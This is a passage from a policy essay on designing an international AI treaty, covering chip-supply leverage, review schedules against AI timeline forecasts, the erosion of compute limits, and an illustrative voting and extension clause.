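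Chip-making gives a few states bargaining power. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed to print the most advanced chips at scale. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips use, Japanese companies supply essential chemicals, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. An AI treaty that relies on counting chips, as the MIRI draft does, would need all these governments to report what their companies produce and to refuse sales to outsiders, and they could ask for a lot in return.

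They would not be fully independent of the United States when they bargained. ASML's machines contain American parts, and in 2019 the Dutch government declined to let the company ship its most advanced model to China after American lobbying. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all rely on the United States for their defence. Taiwan's position is the strangest, because it has the most to withhold but could not expect a seat. Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept the agreement's principles and inspections without becoming a party, as it does with the NPT. Taiwan would then follow the rules without having a vote at any review.

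Data centres are easier to replace. American companies are building a very large campus in Abu Dhabi because land, power and capital are available there, but if the Emirates made difficult demands, later projects could go elsewhere. Cheap energy also attracts data centres, but it is a weak bargaining tool because it is usually available elsewhere. Host states would matter more under an option that Scher and colleagues mention but do not adopt, in which the two powers would move important AI facilities to third countries that could seize or destroy them if either power left the agreement. The hosts would then be guarantors of the treaty, and both powers would need to keep them satisfied.

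Governments have already used access to their markets to change how AI companies behave. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month, until its developer, OpenAI, gave users more information and more control over their data. The European Union can ask for much more because its market is so large. But this pressure affects how companies sell their products, and it would do less to make Washington or Beijing share control of a security treaty. A government that blocked the best AI systems for years would also put its own firms at a disadvantage.

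Every state can still refuse to join the treaty. Scher and colleagues think a halt must cover all countries, and estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest country would reach their level in perhaps a couple of years. A refusal by Britain, France, Israel, South Korea or India could therefore threaten the whole treaty. A poorer state's refusal could also matter, though probably not for long, because chips could be hidden there.

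Under the MIRI draft, states that refused to join could not buy AI chips, and parties could respond to evidence of forbidden work with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. Parties are unlikely to bomb data centres in Russia, Britain, France or India because these states have nuclear weapons, so the four could hold out for better terms more safely than Brazil or Indonesia could.

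A country such as Malawi or Haiti has almost no bargaining power alone, because it makes no advanced chips, hosts no large data centres and buys few AI services. Such states could gain some influence as a group if the treaty needed, say, sixty ratifications to take effect, because the drafters would then have to win their support. Requiring a number of ratifications would also avoid the problem with the comprehensive test ban, which cannot take effect until every state on a list has ratified it, so any one of them can block it.

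States with leverage may also use it only for themselves. Scher and colleagues expect the Council to admit countries with "specific leverage over AI development". Japan or the Netherlands might accept a seat and stop pressing for a general right to vote, much as West Germany got its time limit in 1968 while several non-aligned states got very little. Perhaps eight governments would then share authorship instead of two, and the states left out would have lost their most useful allies.

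States would lose most of this leverage once they joined. A state withdrawing from the MIRI agreement would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment, under the Council's supervision. For the Netherlands or South Korea, that could mean giving up a major industry. In Hirschman's terms, exit would do these states so much harm that threatening it would not strengthen their voice. They would have to secure a voting rule, a time limit and any money before they signed.

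### The calendar

If the drafters finished a text in 2027 and it entered into force in 2028, the parties would first review it in 2033 on the NPT's five-year cycle. If that conference failed, as most recent NPT review conferences have, the next chance would come in 2038.

Current forecasts put the most important changes in AI well before then. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, regularly publishes estimates of when AI will reach certain levels, such as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for that point from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly again.

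If Kokotajlo's estimate is right, the first review, in 2033, would come about five years after AI took over the programming at AI companies. Governments would be assessing rules written before that happened.

A working treaty would slow development, so these forecasts may not hold under one. The group's forecasts are also at the faster end of expert opinion, and it has revised them more than once in 2026. But the five-year cycle would be too slow even if the forecasts were wrong by several years. If the same milestone came in 2032 instead of mid-2028, the parties would still not have held a review conference.

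A simple calculation shows how a fixed limit would age. Let $g$ be the factor by which better methods increase what developers can get from a given amount of computation each year. After $t$ years, a limit of $L$ allows models equivalent to those that would have needed

$$L \times g^{t}$$

when the treaty began. Take $g = 3$ as an assumption, with no restriction on research into methods.

| Meeting schedule | First meeting after entry into force in 2028 | What the original limit allows by then |
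|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 2029 | 3 times as much |
| Every three years, as in the MIRI draft | 2031 | 27 times as much |
| Every five years | 2033 | 243 times as much |

The MIRI draft would slow this growth by banning research into more efficient methods, though MIRI expects some progress to continue anyway. In a treaty without such a ban, the limit would restrict little by 2033 unless somebody had changed it. The drafters would presumably have given the power to change it to a body they controlled, so at the first review the other states would be discussing five years of decisions they had no part in.

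Koremenos's model also supports short terms for an AI treaty. The first few years of such a treaty might show more about who was gaining from it than the NPT's first years could, since inspectors or statisticians can measure training runs, chip sales and access to AI services. But frequent meetings would achieve nothing without a rule that allows decisions, as twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons suggest.

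### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. Its term and extension vote come from the NPT, its two-year reserve from Finke, and its voting rule and funding from the ozone treaty.

1. *Term.* The treaty lasts for five years.
2. *Extension.* At the fourth yearly meeting, the parties vote on another five years. If the vote fails, the limits continue for up to two years after the term ends, and the parties can vote again. After that, the treaty ends.
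3. *Meetings.* All parties meet every year and can change the numerical limits. A change binds every party after ninety days.
4. *Votes.* If the parties cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the states on List A and a majority of the others. List A contains the states that host more than a set amount of AI computing power.
5. *Attendance.* The states on List A pay for two delegates from every party below a set level of income.

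Suppose the treaty has 100 parties, ten of them on List A, and all 100 vote. A decision needs 67 votes, including at least six from List A. Even if all ten List A states vote in favour, they still need 57 of the other 90.

| Who votes against | Can they block a decision? |
|---|---|
| The United States or China alone | No |
| The United States and China together | No; they need three more List A states |
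| Any five List A states | Yes |
| 33 states outside List A | No |
| 34 states outside List A | Yes |

The effect of a blocking vote depends on the decision. If 34 states outside List A oppose a looser limit, the stricter one stays, so the leading powers could not relax the rules by private agreement. If five List A states oppose a stricter limit, the old one stays. If either group opposes an extension, the two-year reserve begins when the term ends. The parties could then offer each other concessions for a second vote without leaving AI unregulated in the meantime, as long-range nuclear weapons were when New START expired.

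The separate majority for states outside List A is almost redundant. With ten states on the list, the two-thirds rule already requires more than half of the others. The separate majority would matter only if the list grew to 34 states or more.

The length of List A matters far more. It takes half of its members, rounded up, to block a decision.

| States on List A | Votes from the list that block a decision |
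|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 |

If the list contains only the United States and China, each has a veto, and the clause gives the same result as the MIRI Council's consensus rule. With three or four members, the two can block a decision together, but once the list has five they need an ally. The drafters would therefore try to keep the list short, and the computing power threshold would be one of the most contested numbers in the treaty. China would have particular reason to oppose a long list, since most of the states likely to join it, such as Japan, Britain and the Emirates, are American partners.

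Attendance also affects the count. If all ten List A states come but only 50 of the other 90 do, a decision needs 40 votes, and a united List A needs only 30 others to pass it. That is one-third of the states outside the list, compared with almost two-thirds at a full meeting. Paying for delegates to attend would be cheap. Sending two people from each of 60 poorer parties would cost $960,000 a year, assuming $8,000 a person. Funding attendance would not supply the technical knowledge that Song found missing, so the delegates would also need independent advice from something like the UN panel.

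The extension vote is most open to criticism. Finke points out that if AI developers expect an agreement to lapse, they can spend its last years preparing to expand, and that the renewal date gives them an occasion to lobby governments. A threat to let the treaty expire may also not be credible. Few non-nuclear states wanted the NPT to end in 1995, and few small states would want an unrestricted AI race in 2033. The two-year reserve makes the threat safer to use, because a vote against extension would no longer end the treaty immediately. But a state that plainly wanted the treaty to survive could still hold out for only modest concessions.

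The rule also cannot keep a superpower in the treaty if it would rather leave than accept a vote it has lost. American withdrawal would damage an AI treaty more than the votes of 34 small states could repair, and everyone at the meeting would know it. But the United States would have joined mainly to restrain China, and China to restrain the United States, so if either withdrew, it would free the other from the treaty's limits. A government outvoted on one year's limit would have to decide whether avoiding that limit was worth facing an unrestricted rival.
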